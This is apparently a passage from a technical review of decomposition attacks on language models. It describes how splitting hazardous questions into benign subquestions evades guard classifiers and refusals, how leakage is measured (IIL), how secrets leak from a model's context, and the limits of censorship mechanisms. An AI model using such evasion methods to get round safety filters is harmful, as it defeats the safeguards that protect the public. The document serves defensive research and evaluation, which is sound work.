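| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 as released | After training on the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

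Brown and colleagues trained Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts. This favoured the defender, because the same attacking model wrote all the prompts. Even so, Llama Guard ranked a safe subquestion as more harmful than an unsafe one about a quarter of the time.

An AUC of 0.76 may sound usable, but attacks are rare, and rare events make false alarms expensive. When one prompt in 100 came from an attack and Brown and colleagues set the prompt-by-prompt classifier to catch 90 percent of those, only 1.5 percent of its flags were correct. Picking prompts at random would have been right 1 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, the classifier must have flagged about 60 percent of the safe prompts. (The paper gives 98.5 percent under "FPR", but that is the share of flags that were wrong.)

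These numbers don't predict how a filter would do on a real service, because neither group of prompts came from ordinary users. Most real traffic has nothing to do with pathogens or hacking, and a classifier could easily pass it as harmless. The labels are also questionable, because Brown and colleagues labelled each subquestion according to the question it came from. If a subquestion of a refused question is textbook material, a classifier that passes it has classified the text correctly, but the test counts a miss. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the labels, and a better classifier couldn't fix it.

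Brown and colleagues found similar evidence in another model, Llama 3 8B, when they plotted its internal activations for each prompt. Most subquestions fell near the questions the model answered, while jailbreaks fell near the ones it refused. Splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look more benign. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are suggestive at best.

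Glukhov and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, with weaker models. They counted how often Llama Guard 3 flagged a question or an answer during an attack, which typically took six exchanges:

| Attacking model | Method | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR jailbreak | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.03 | 0.11 |
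| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR jailbreak | 0.13 | 0.58 |

With the same attacking model, decomposition set off the filter three to seven times less often than the jailbreak. But the choice of attacking model mattered about as much. On biology questions, the filter flagged Llama's jailbreaks less often than Mistral's subquestions.

Newer guard models also let most of the pieces through. Kothamasu and colleagues showed Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 4.1 the subtasks from their simulated company, without the overall task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guards labelled 97.3, 96.5 and 97.0 percent of them benign, respectively. When people checked 150 of the subtasks, they agreed with each guard at least 94 percent of the time, which suggests the guards missed nothing obvious.

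Tasks in this test have six subtasks on average. If a guard flags 3 percent of subtasks and the flags are independent, about one task in six will contain at least one flag. That might be a useful warning, but only if the guards flag ordinary office work much less often, and this test did not measure how often they do.

### Models do refuse some of the pieces

Models often refuse subquestions that the argument so far has treated as harmless. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0 percent of the subquestions, and GPT-5 also answered fewer than half. Refusal training evidently carries over to many subquestions, and Brown and colleagues found that the attack worked better on models that answered more of them.

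A refusal hinders the attacker less when they can do without the refused piece. Out of twelve subquestions, GPT-5 would still have answered nearly six on average, and those answers may contain much of the same information as the refused ones. In Kothamasu and colleagues' test, the subtasks depend on one another, like steps in a procedure. No agent that refused a subtask completed the whole task, so a single well-placed refusal can be enough to stop tasks of that kind.

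An attacker can also try to jailbreak only the subquestions that the model refuses. Brown and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 126 easier biology questions. The model then answered every subquestion, but the attacker's score rose only from 84 to 87 percent, or about four questions, so the refused subquestions had apparently mattered little.

The refusal rate for pieces also depends on how well the task was split. Kothamasu and colleagues compared their tasks with those in MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that converts existing harmful requests into multi-step ones. The three agents in the comparison refused 20.3 to 54.5 percent of MT-AgentRisk's whole tasks and 7.4 to 24.4 percent of the split versions. On Kothamasu and colleagues' own tasks, two of the agents refused about 90 percent of the whole tasks, yet all three refused only 1.8 to 6.2 percent of the split ones. So a model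 can refuse one set of whole tasks more often than another, yet refuse that set less often once it is split cleanly. A high refusal rate on badly split tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a more skilful attacker.

### Partial refusals

Liao and colleagues made the most detailed count of how models respond to subquestions. They had Llama 3.1 70B classify 24,000 replies, 3,000 from each of eight models. An outright refusal gives nothing useful beyond generic advice. A partial refusal contains a refusal or a caution but still offers some information relevant to the question. Any other reply counts as no refusal, even if it is vague. The figures are percentages:

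| Model | Outright refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4 | 8.7 | 85.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2 | 11.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 4.1 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 4.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.6 |

DeepSeek-Chat has the highest refusal rate of the eight models if only outright refusals count, and GPT-5.2 ranks fifth. If partial refusals also count, GPT-5.2 ranks first, at 21 percent. A refusal rate published without a definition could be based on either count.

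Liao and colleagues think DeepSeek-Chat's combined answers were less useful because its outright refusals left the composer with less material. That is plausible, since an 11 percent refusal rate would leave a gap in up to 44 percent of five-question sets if the refusals were independent. But DeepSeek-Chat differs from the other models in many other ways. A more direct test would compare its results on aims where it refused at least one question with its results on aims where it answered every question.

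A partial refusal can still help an attacker. When one subquestion asked how to keep a false emergency alert believable, DeepSeek-Chat refused. GPT-5.2 declined to help with a false alert, but then listed what makes a genuine one credible, which would be useful to a hoaxer as well as an emergency planner. Gemma3-1B didn't refuse, but its answer was so general that it offered less than GPT-5.2's partial refusal. The subquestion still mentioned a *false* alert, so some of the refusals in the table probably occurred because the task was split clumsily.

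Replies like GPT-5.2's are close to what OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for. A general answer is often the best available response to a person with one question, but it may also give an attacker who is collecting answers everything they needed from that question.

Liao and colleagues call partial refusal the critical failure mode for these attacks, but they give limited evidence for this. A response counted as a partial refusal only if it contained relevant information, which doesn't show that the information made the combined answers more harmful. GPT-5.2 answered 79 percent of the subquestions without any refusal, and those answers alone might explain why its combined answers did so well. Recombining its answers without the partial refusals would show how much the partial refusals contributed.

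### What a refusal rate can support

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines a particular set of requests with particular wording. This is useful because many people who want harmful help ask for it plainly, and a model that refuses 99 percent of plain requests will turn most of them away. A sudden drop in the rate between two versions of a model is also a sign that something went wrong in training.

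A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model gives attackers little help, because the rate leaves out what the model did answer. Refusal rates also can't rank models by danger. In Liao and colleagues' study, Qwen3-0.6B refused the fewest subquestions, but its combined answers got the lowest average rating for usefulness to the attacker. Liao and colleagues warn that the refusal rate is "not a standalone safety score".

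Glukhov and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that robustness "provides a false sense of safety". That criticism is fair if a developer cites resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that a model can't contribute to a weapon, but too harsh if the developer claims only that the model resists direct requests.

Developers could add subquestions to their tests, but the refusal rate for those would also be easy to misread. A model could reach 100 percent by refusing every question about microbiology. The rate is informative only when compared with the refusal rate for matched benign requests, in which ordinary users ask for the same things. When attackers and ordinary users word their requests identically, a stateless safeguard can't raise one rate without raising the other.

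## How can leaked knowledge be measured?

Researchers can estimate how much an attacker learned from a model's answers by testing the attacker before and after the exchange. Glukhov and colleagues do this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, treating the correct answer to each as forbidden. Their attacker is a small language model, so they can measure the probability it assigns to writing each option next. They record the correct option's probability when the attacker has only the question, and again when it also has notes from its exchange with the strong model. They use these two probabilities to calculate a score called impermissible information leakage (IIL).

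### Belief before and after

Let p₀ be the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer before the exchange, and p₁ its belief afterwards. Then

IIL = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

An attacker with no idea which of four options is right gives each a probability of 0.25. If the strong model's answers raise the probability of the right option to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. If the answers leave the probability unchanged, the leakage is 0, because ln(1) = 0.

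The logarithm of the ratio would be a simpler measure by itself, but it ignores where the attacker ends up:

| Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio alone | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

Belief grows ninefold in both of the last two rows, but an attacker at 0.9 is nearly sure of the forbidden answer, while one at 0.009 still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by p₁ so that an increase counts for little unless the attacker ends up believing the answer. They considered but rejected counting how many more questions the attacker gets right, because an attacker whose confidence rises from 40 to 90 percent may have picked the right option both times, leaving the count unchanged.

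The 2025 version of their paper includes an example of a large change. The attacker, Mistral 7B, at first assigned a probability of 84 percent to a wrong option and 10 percent to the right one. The answers to three subquestions raised the probability of the right option to 98.5 percent, a leakage of about 2.25. A jailbreak on the same question raised it to 80 percent, a leakage of about 1.66. In both cases, the filters let through the replies that changed the attacker's answer.

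### Several forbidden answers and many possible replies

Some questions have more than one forbidden answer. If the question is how to write a piece of malware, every working program counts as a forbidden answer. For such questions, Glukhov and colleagues calculate p₁ × log(p₁/p₀) for each forbidden answer and add the results.

This measures the leakage of an exchange that has already happened. A provider deciding what to allow has to consider every reply the model might give, so Glukhov and colleagues also define an expected leakage, the average over all possible replies weighted by their probability. Suppose an attacker starts at 0.25, and the reply will raise this to 0.85 with probability 1/4 or lower it to 0.05 with probability 3/4. The leakage is 1.04 in the first case and −0.08 in the second, so the expected leakage is about 0.20.

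Glukhov and colleagues prove that expected leakage is never negative, although a single exchange can have a negative score. The proof assumes an ideal reasoner, whose beliefs after each possible reply average out to the initial belief, as 0.85 and 0.05 do here. A small language model that treats everything in its input as true would not meet that assumption.

Expected leakage closely resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. But mutual information adds up the terms for all the answers, including harmless ones. If an attacker starts at 25 percent on each of four options and becomes certain of a harmless one, the score over all four options is ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if the attacker had become certain of the forbidden answer. The IIL is 0. Glukhov and colleagues reject mutual information because limiting it would require a provider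 to prevent people from becoming confident in harmless answers, which is unnecessary.

Expected leakage does keep one useful property of mutual information, the chain rule. The leakage from a series of answers equals the leakage from the first, plus what the second adds given the first, and so on. This helps prove limits on what a whole series can reveal.

### Decomposition compared with a jailbreak

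In the October 2024 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues used IIL to compare decomposition with the PAIR jailbreak. They used only the WMDP questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry, so that the filter would block anyone who asked them directly. They attacked Llama 3.1 70B. Llama Guard 3 checked its inputs and outputs, and a smaller classifier checked the inputs for jailbreaks.

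The attackers were Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had been safety-trained. In each decomposition attack, the attacker wrote three subquestions, took notes on the replies, and then wrote three more. The researchers left out questions on which the attacker was already nearly certain of one option, and ran the decomposition attack five times on each remaining question.

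The table gives the average IIL with its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Attacker | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
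| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

With natural logarithms, an attacker who started at 25 percent would score 0.95 by reaching about 81 percent, and 0.43 by reaching about 55 percent. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, and many different mixtures of results can produce the same average.

Decomposition scored higher in all four comparisons, but the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. Mistral's difference on biology is the largest, but its p-value of 0.034 would not be significant after the usual correction for making four comparisons. Both Llama results would still be significant. Decomposition also triggered Llama Guard less often, as the flag counts in the previous section showed.

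The choice of questions put the jailbreak at a disadvantage. It had to get past a filter that was known to flag the question and still get a clear answer, and Glukhov and colleagues suggest that these two aims conflicted. A decomposition attack has a real advantage because it never has to send the question, but the size of that advantage in this experiment depends on the questions having been selected with the same filter that guarded the model.

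The experiment also has no control like the one Jones and colleagues used, in which the attacker answers its own subquestions. IIL therefore counts any improvement from working in steps as leakage from the strong model.

Glukhov and colleagues replaced this experiment with a larger one in the peer-reviewed 2025 version, so the figures in the table don't appear there. The larger experiment used 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, with three attackers and four target models. Decomposition again extracted more information than PAIR on average, and it often needed fewer than the six exchanges allowed.

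One of the four models was a copy of Llama 3.1 70B that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On its own, it scored 44.2 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 81.9 percent for the original, yet decomposition worked about as well against it. Unlearning may have removed the hazardous answers but left the textbook knowledge needed to answer the subquestions. Or much of the measured leakage may have come from the attacker's own reasoning in both cases. The missing control would help to tell these explanations apart.

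Decomposition failed on some questions because the attacker left out context that the strong model needed. It also failed on some purely factual questions, such as what quantity of a substance is harmful, where the attacker's subquestion simply repeated the original. A question can't be split if its answer is a single fact that nobody could deduce from other facts. Glukhov and colleagues found more such questions in chemistry, which may be why chemistry scored lower than biology.

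### Problems with the measure

IIL depends heavily on the choice of attacker. Suppose the same answers raise a novice's chance of being right from 0.05 to 0.6 and a trained chemist's from 0.5 to 0.95. The IIL is 1.49 for the novice and 0.61 for the chemist, although the chemist is much more likely to be right. Like misuse uplift, IIL measures how much the strong model contributed, not how dangerous the attacker has become. It is suitable for comparing two strong models when the attacker is the same, but Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that comparing attackers is harder because they start with different beliefs. The table therefore can't show whether Mistral was a better attacker than Llama or started out knowing less.

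A single question can also dominate an average if the attacker starts with very little belief in the right answer, because IIL has no upper limit as p₀ approaches zero. Language models do assign such small probabilities. In the Mistral example, the option the model first favoured ended at 0.013 percent. If the right answer to another question rose from there to 98.5 percent, that question would score 8.8 and add 0.25 to an average over 35 biology questions, nearly as much as Llama's entire jailbreak score of 0.28. Leaving out questions on which the attacker is nearly certain doesn't prevent this, since an attacker that splits its belief between two wrong options can give the right one almost no probability.

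As an attacker's belief falls below its starting value, the score first drops and then rises back to 0. An attacker whose belief falls from 0.25 to 0.10 scores −0.09. One whose belief falls to 0.01 has been misled more badly but scores −0.03, and one whose belief falls to 0 scores 0, the same as an attacker who learned nothing. Misleading answers therefore hardly lower the average. If half of all exchanges raise an attacker's belief from 0.25 to 0.9 and the other half lower it to 0, the average IIL is 0.58, even though the average belief has risen only from 0.25 to 0.45.

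Adding up the leakage from several forbidden answers can also overstate what the attacker gained. Suppose two programs would work equally well as malware, and the attacker gives each a probability of 0.45. After the exchange, the attacker gives one 0.9 and the other 0. The IIL is 0.62, although the attacker was 90 percent sure of having a working program both before and after.

The plain difference, p₁ − p₀, avoids most of these problems. It is never greater than 1, and it falls steadily as belief falls. It also preserves the contrast that Glukhov and colleagues wanted, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.008. But it can't replace expected leakage, because an ideal reasoner's beliefs average out to the starting belief, so the expected difference is zero however much the replies reveal. The plain difference is therefore better for reporting experiments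 with known answers, and IIL is better for proving limits.

Neither measure shows whether someone could carry out a harmful task, because the attacker only has to recognise the right answer among the options. Brown and colleagues' biology test has the same weakness. Glukhov and colleagues also note that experts did not consider the WMDP questions and answers explicitly dangerous, so the experiment treats the answers as forbidden only by convention. In principle, the forbidden set could contain every working program or procedure, but nobody can list them all. Researchers would have to estimate the attacker's chance of producing one from repeated attempts, and that estimate is often zero. On the ten Cybench exercises described earlier, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and more than a third with help. Its misuse uplift is easy to calculate, but its IIL would be infinite because its estimated chance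 of success alone is zero.

### Measures from the study of information flow

Computer scientists have faced similar problems in measuring how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. The traditional approach defined leakage as a reduction in the attacker's uncertainty. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argued in *Belief in Information Flow* that this approach fails when the attacker starts with a mistaken belief.

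Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) repeat an example of this failure in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*. The secret is 00, 10 or 11, and the attacker assigns these probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program's output then rules out 00, leaving the other two at 1/2 each. The attacker has learned the first digit but is less certain of the secret than before, so the traditional measure gives a leakage of −0.33 bits. IIL does better here because it is positive. If the secret is 10, the attacker's belief in it has risen from 1/16 to 1/2, and the IIL is about 1.04 in natural logs.

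Soares and colleagues trace such failures to using the attacker's belief both to guide the attacker's guess and to score it. They separate the two uses and score the guess against the best available knowledge of the truth. IIL uses the truth to select which answer counts, but then multiplies by the attacker's belief in that answer, which is why a badly misled attacker's score climbs back to zero.

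Clarkson and colleagues had instead used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much closer the attacker's beliefs moved to the truth. When the truth is a single known answer, their measure reduces to log(p₁/p₀), the same log ratio that Glukhov and colleagues found inadequate. It correctly gives a lower score to a more badly misled attacker, but it gives the same score to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

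Pointwise maximal leakage measures leaked knowledge without assuming that the attacker has a particular aim. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) describes each possible aim as a function that assigns a gain to every combination of guess and secret. For one aim, the leakage is the attacker's expected gain after seeing the output divided by the expected gain before. The measure is the largest such ratio over all possible aims. This is sensible for a database, where almost any fact about a person might be private. Applied to a language model, it would count a good chemistry lesson as a leak, because someone could aim to learn chemistry. It also gives a ratio of at least 9 when the attacker's belief in any one answer rises from 0.001 to 0.009, because an attacker might gain only if that answer is correct.

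### Other measures for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to estimate how many queries an attack needs. If each reply reveals I bits about the attacker's target and the attacker accepts an error rate of ε, the attack needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries by their formula. At an error rate of 1 percent and 0.1 bits per query, that is about 66 queries.

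In tests on seven models, using attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information in each reply. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the model's probabilities for each token, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

The formula can't be a strict minimum when replies reveal a lot. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit, so one reply can reveal it completely, but the formula would require about seven queries for an error rate of 1 percent. It is more plausible as a rule of thumb when each reply reveals little. For decomposition attacks, the choice of target matters more. In Kaneko and Baldwin's jailbreak experiments, the target was whether a classifier flagged the reply as harmful, so their measure concerns how quickly an attacker can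 get a forbidden output, not what the attacker learns from permitted ones.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) study a setting closer to a decomposition attack in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They gave several AI agents separate tables of harmless records, such as customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned them and tried to infer a private fact that none of the tables contained. One score records whether the final inference was correct, and another records whether the attacker obtained every intermediate fact it needed. Comparing the two scores shows whether a failed attack missed some of the facts or combined them incorrectly, which IIL can't show.

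Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan, so their results approximate the most that could leak to an attacker who knows how to split the task. Attackers succeeded in more than 60 percent of the sensitive cases when the agents' ordinary reasoning was the only defence. The scoring works because each private fact has one exact value, such as Dodd's salary in the college database.

### Secrets in a model's context

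Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, study a different kind of inference. An AI assistant often has private information in its context, the text it receives along with a request. Fairoze and colleagues test whether harmless replies reveal that information, using a game:

- The researchers choose a secret at random and put it in the model's context.
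- The attacker sends a fixed number of permitted prompts and reads the replies.
- The attacker guesses something about the secret.

In one experiment, eight commercial models were instructed to protect a secret number, and all refused to reveal it when asked directly. An attacker trained on replies from Claude Opus 4.6 could still work out four-digit numbers exactly in 82 percent of cases from replies to ordinary requests. Fairoze and colleagues think models avoid writing the number they are protecting, and the attacker can detect its absence. The attacker had to know the number's length, and two of the eight models revealed nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits.

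Like the inferential adversary in a decomposition attack, this attacker learns something forbidden from permitted replies. But this attacker infers one user's information from statistical patterns in the replies, whereas the replies in a decomposition attack openly state useful facts about the world.

The study also shows that a measurement can depend heavily on who reads the replies. In another experiment, the attacker had to tell whether particular memories about a user were in Claude's context. Fairoze and colleagues scored this by advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Their trained attacker scored 0.319, while a language model that looked for explicit mentions scored 0.058. Part of the gap arose because the language model was more cautious, but at the same rate of false alarms the trained attacker still found 14.0 percent of the memories, compared with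 the language model's 8.2 percent. An IIL score from an untrained 7B model may similarly understate what a better reader could learn from the same answers.

Fairoze and colleagues choose each number at random, so they know that an attacker's initial chance of guessing two digits is exactly 1 in 100, or 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced this to 0.54 bits. The reduction of 6.10 bits is the average of log₂(p₁/p₀). Tiny values of p₀ can distort such averages in other studies, but not here, because p₀ is the same for every secret. For dangerous knowledge, p₀ is harder to establish because researchers can't choose the facts of chemistry at random. An attacker may already partly know them, so researchers have to estimate p₀ for each attacker and each question.

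## Can a provider limit the leakage and keep the model useful?

Glukhov and colleagues propose that an AI company set a limit on how much an attacker may learn in total, measured as impermissible information leakage, and censor its model's answers to stay within that limit. They call this guarantee information censorship. Like differential privacy, it covers a whole series of answers. They also prove two results about how much less useful this makes the model.

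### The guarantee

A censorship mechanism, M, is any procedure that takes the model's reply and decides what the user receives. It may pass the reply on, change it or withhold it. To define the guarantee, the provider fixes a forbidden question q, a class of attackers Φ with different initial beliefs about the answer, a number of queries k and a limit ε. M is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if, for every attacker in Φ and every set of k queries,

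expected leakage about q from the k replies ≤ ε.

The limit has to hold for every attacker and every set of queries, because the provider doesn't know who will ask or what they will ask. In each case, it restricts only the average leakage over the replies M might give, so an occasional reply can leak much more than ε.

A provider can't check every set of queries. Even with a thousand possible questions, there are more than a quadrillion sets of six. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit the leakage from a single answer and study how it adds up across answers.

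### Does leakage add up?

Suppose that each answer, taken alone, has an expected leakage of at most ε. The composition theorem in Glukhov and colleagues' paper gives this limit for k answers:

total leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k.

Each D measures dependence between the model's answers. D₃, for example, is how much the third answer would reveal about the first two to someone who already knew the forbidden answer. These terms are zero if the forbidden answer fully determines the model's answers, or if the model's answers are independent of one another given the forbidden answer. The total leakage is then at most kε, so six answers with a limit of 0.1 each could leak no more than 0.6.

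The dependence terms can be large. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) study a relative of differential privacy in which the database's owner lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs that attackers might hold. They construct a procedure that releases the real database next to a decoy. The secret is true in one of the two and false in the other, and the one in which it is true always comes first. Every release has this form, so a single release reveals nothing about the secret. But a second release contains a new decoy, so the database that appears both times is almost certainly the real one, and its position reveals the secret. Here kε is zero, so the dependence term accounts for everything the attacker learns. A language model's answers about one subject also share many facts besides the forbidden one, so a provider can't assume that the terms are zero.

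The theorem can fail even when the dependence terms are zero. Suppose an attacker thinks the forbidden answer has a 10 percent chance of being right and gives two harmless alternatives 45 percent each. One reply correctly states whether the first alternative is right, and another does the same for the second. Each reply alone has an expected leakage of 0.06, since ruling out one alternative raises the forbidden answer's probability only to 18 percent. The right answer fully determines both replies, so the dependence term is zero and the theorem's limit is 0.12. But the two replies together always settle the question, and their expected leakage is 0.23.

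The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which is the same in the 2024 preprint and the peer-reviewed version. That step treats a sum as the mutual information between the new reply and the earlier ones, which can't be negative. But the sum can be negative, because leakage counts only forbidden answers and the sum therefore includes only the cases in which a forbidden answer is right. In the example it is −0.11, the gap between 0.12 and 0.23.

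A result in *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) inspired the theorem. That result uses ordinary mutual information, for which the argument works. Mutual information is never smaller than expected leakage, so a provider could get a valid guarantee by limiting mutual information instead. But this would restrict the model much more. Each reply in the example has a mutual information of 0.69, more than eleven times its leakage, mostly because it teaches the attacker about harmless answers.

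The failure matters for decomposition attacks, because pieces that rule out different alternatives may together leave only one.

The theorem also requires the attacker to fix all the questions in advance, which basic composition for differential privacy does not. It therefore doesn't apply to the two-round attack in Glukhov and colleagues' own experiments.

### Answering at random

To show what a censorship mechanism could look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. For each query, the provider returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. An empty reply leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is t times that of the real answer. If L is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak to any attacker in the class, the provider sets

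t = ε / L,

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. The same t applies to every question, so an empty reply doesn't hint that the question was close to something dangerous, as a refusal by a database's auditing program can.

Suppose the provider allows a total leakage of 0.6 over six queries, and the dependence terms are zero. By the composition theorem, each answer may leak 0.1. If a single answer could leak 1.2, then t = 0.1/1.2, so the model answers about 8 percent of the time. If the same total has to cover 60 queries, each answer may leak only 0.01, and the model answers less than 1 percent of the time.

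The provider may meet this budget and still give the attacker the whole secret. If one real answer is enough, an attacker who asks the same question six times has a 41 percent chance of getting it, since 1 − (11/12)⁶ ≈ 0.41. The expected leakage is about 0.41 × 1.2 ≈ 0.49, which is within the limit of 0.6. But a company worried about a biological weapon would be unlikely to accept a 41 percent chance of disclosure. Nuradha and Goldfeld acknowledge that limits on the average may not be enough alone in some applications, and suggest that designers use them for the less sensitive stages of a system.

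Random answers protect people better in surveys, where some respondents give a false answer by chance, so the interviewer can't be sure that any particular "yes" is true. But someone who gets a real answer from the censored model can tell that it is real. To create similar doubt, the provider would have to send plausible wrong answers, which would also mislead honest users.

Randomised response works well against an attacker who needs many pieces and gets only one try at each. If an attack needs five answers and t is one twelfth, all five will arrive about once in 250,000 attempts. Randomised response also reduces the damage from the flaw in the composition theorem. At the same t, the two replies in the earlier example rarely both arrive, so their combined leakage is 0.0107, slightly above the permitted 0.0100. Both advantages shrink as the attacker gets more tries.

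### What honest users lose

The first of the two results about usefulness concerns randomised response. If an empty reply is worth nothing to an honest user, then

expected usefulness with the mechanism / expected usefulness without it = t.

In the example, users would get a twelfth of the value they get now. A user would need twelve tries on average to get one answer. The provider couldn't allow unlimited retries, because attackers would use them too.

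This result depends on the safe reply being worthless to users. If the provider instead sent a general explanation worth 30 percent of a full answer, users would keep about 36 percent of the value rather than 8 percent. OpenAI's safe-completions are replies of this kind, but the 36 percent figure holds only if the general explanation leaks nothing to attackers.

The second result applies to every mechanism that keeps the expected leakage from a reply below ε. Glukhov and colleagues assume that an honest user also wants information and measure the user's gain by mutual information. They prove that the gain from one reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

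- ε, the leakage limit;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question;
- the amount the reply reveals about harmless answers to the attacker's question.

The provider has to calculate this sum for every forbidden question and every attacker in the class. The smallest result is the limit on the user's gain, so the forbidden question closest to what the user wants to know will tend to determine that limit.

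For example, suppose a student is choosing among four equally likely answers, so becoming certain would mean gaining ln 4, or 1.39. Let ε be 0.1, and suppose the reply reveals nothing about harmless answers. If the student and the attacker want the same fact, the second quantity is zero and the student can gain at most 0.1. If knowing the attacker's answer would narrow the student's four options to two, the second quantity is ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit rises to 0.79. If the two questions are unrelated, the second quantity is 1.39 and the limit is 1.49, which is enough for the student to become certain.

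### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that effective defences will inevitably make models less useful. The second result supports this for knowledge that both honest users and attackers want. Sun and colleagues later proved a related trade-off for monitors. It applies to every rule for allowing or blocking requests, including randomized rules, when attackers' requests can't be told apart from other people's.

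The result gives only an upper limit on what a user can gain, so it does not show that the loss of usefulness has to be large. How tight the limit is depends on how much honest and forbidden questions overlap. The overlap is probably close to zero for questions about poetry but may be considerable for questions about virology, for which the paper gives no estimate.

The loss of eleven twelfths comes from this mechanism's use of one t for every question. Because t depends on the most dangerous answer the model could give to anyone, someone who wants a bread recipe gets an empty reply as often as someone asking about nerve agents. A provider could keep the same limit on each answer by choosing a separate t for each question. A question whose answer leaks at most 0.05 would always get an answer, one whose answer leaks 0.4 would get one a quarter of the time, and only the most dangerous questions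 would get one as rarely as 8 percent of the time. The provider would need a good estimate of how much the answer to each question leaks, which is much harder than labelling a text as safe or unsafe.

A provider could also remove part of an answer instead of withholding all of it. If one paragraph helps a student and another helps only an attacker, deleting the second limits the leakage without hurting the student. Privacy researchers treat such choices as an optimisation problem. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) mentions one version, the privacy funnel, which looks for the release that preserves the most useful information for a given amount of private information leaked, measuring both by mutual information. Randomly withholding answers is seldom the best solution to a problem like this, so a better mechanism could probably keep the model much more useful, though it still couldn't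 exceed the limit in the second result.

### Could a provider calculate the budget?

To set t, the provider has to know L, the worst-case leakage from a single answer, which depends on which attackers it considers. If the model states the forbidden answer and the attacker believes it, the leakage is ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the attacker's initial belief in that answer. The example's 1.2 corresponds to an attacker who starts at 30 percent. If the attacker starts at 1 percent, the leakage is 4.6 and t falls to about 2 percent. At one in a million, the leakage is 13.8 and t is 0.7 percent. Without a lower limit on initial belief, L is infinite and the model can never answer.

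Glukhov and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming an ideal reasoner, for whom each reply is as likely as the attacker expects. Someone who gives an answer a 1 percent chance of being right would then expect confirmation only 1 percent of the time, so the expected leakage is 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.05. On this assumption, the expected leakage from a question with a single forbidden answer never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. But a model that can produce the right answer will give it however unlikely the attacker thought it was. A provider that relied on the expected leakage would be unprotected against an attacker who started out badly wrong and was then corrected, as many novices probably would be.

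The provider also needs a list of forbidden questions, and the guarantee doesn't cover any question missing from it. Nobody can list every dangerous thing a person might want to know. Even for one question on the list, the provider would have to consider every possible prompt. Experiments can show how much the best known attack extracts, but a better attack might extract more. If a provider sets t assuming L is 1.2 when it is actually 2.4, every answer may leak twice the permitted amount.

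Finally, the provider has to know k. It can count the queries from one account, but Sun and colleagues consider attackers who can keep opening accounts that the service can't link to each other. If t is one twelfth and an attacker tries each of five pieces up to thirty times, the chance of collecting them all is about 68 percent, compared with one in 250,000 for a single try at each. That takes at most 150 requests, which 25 accounts could send without any of them exceeding the limit of six. To prevent this, the provider would have to divide the budget among all the accounts that one person might control, and honest customers would get almost no answers.

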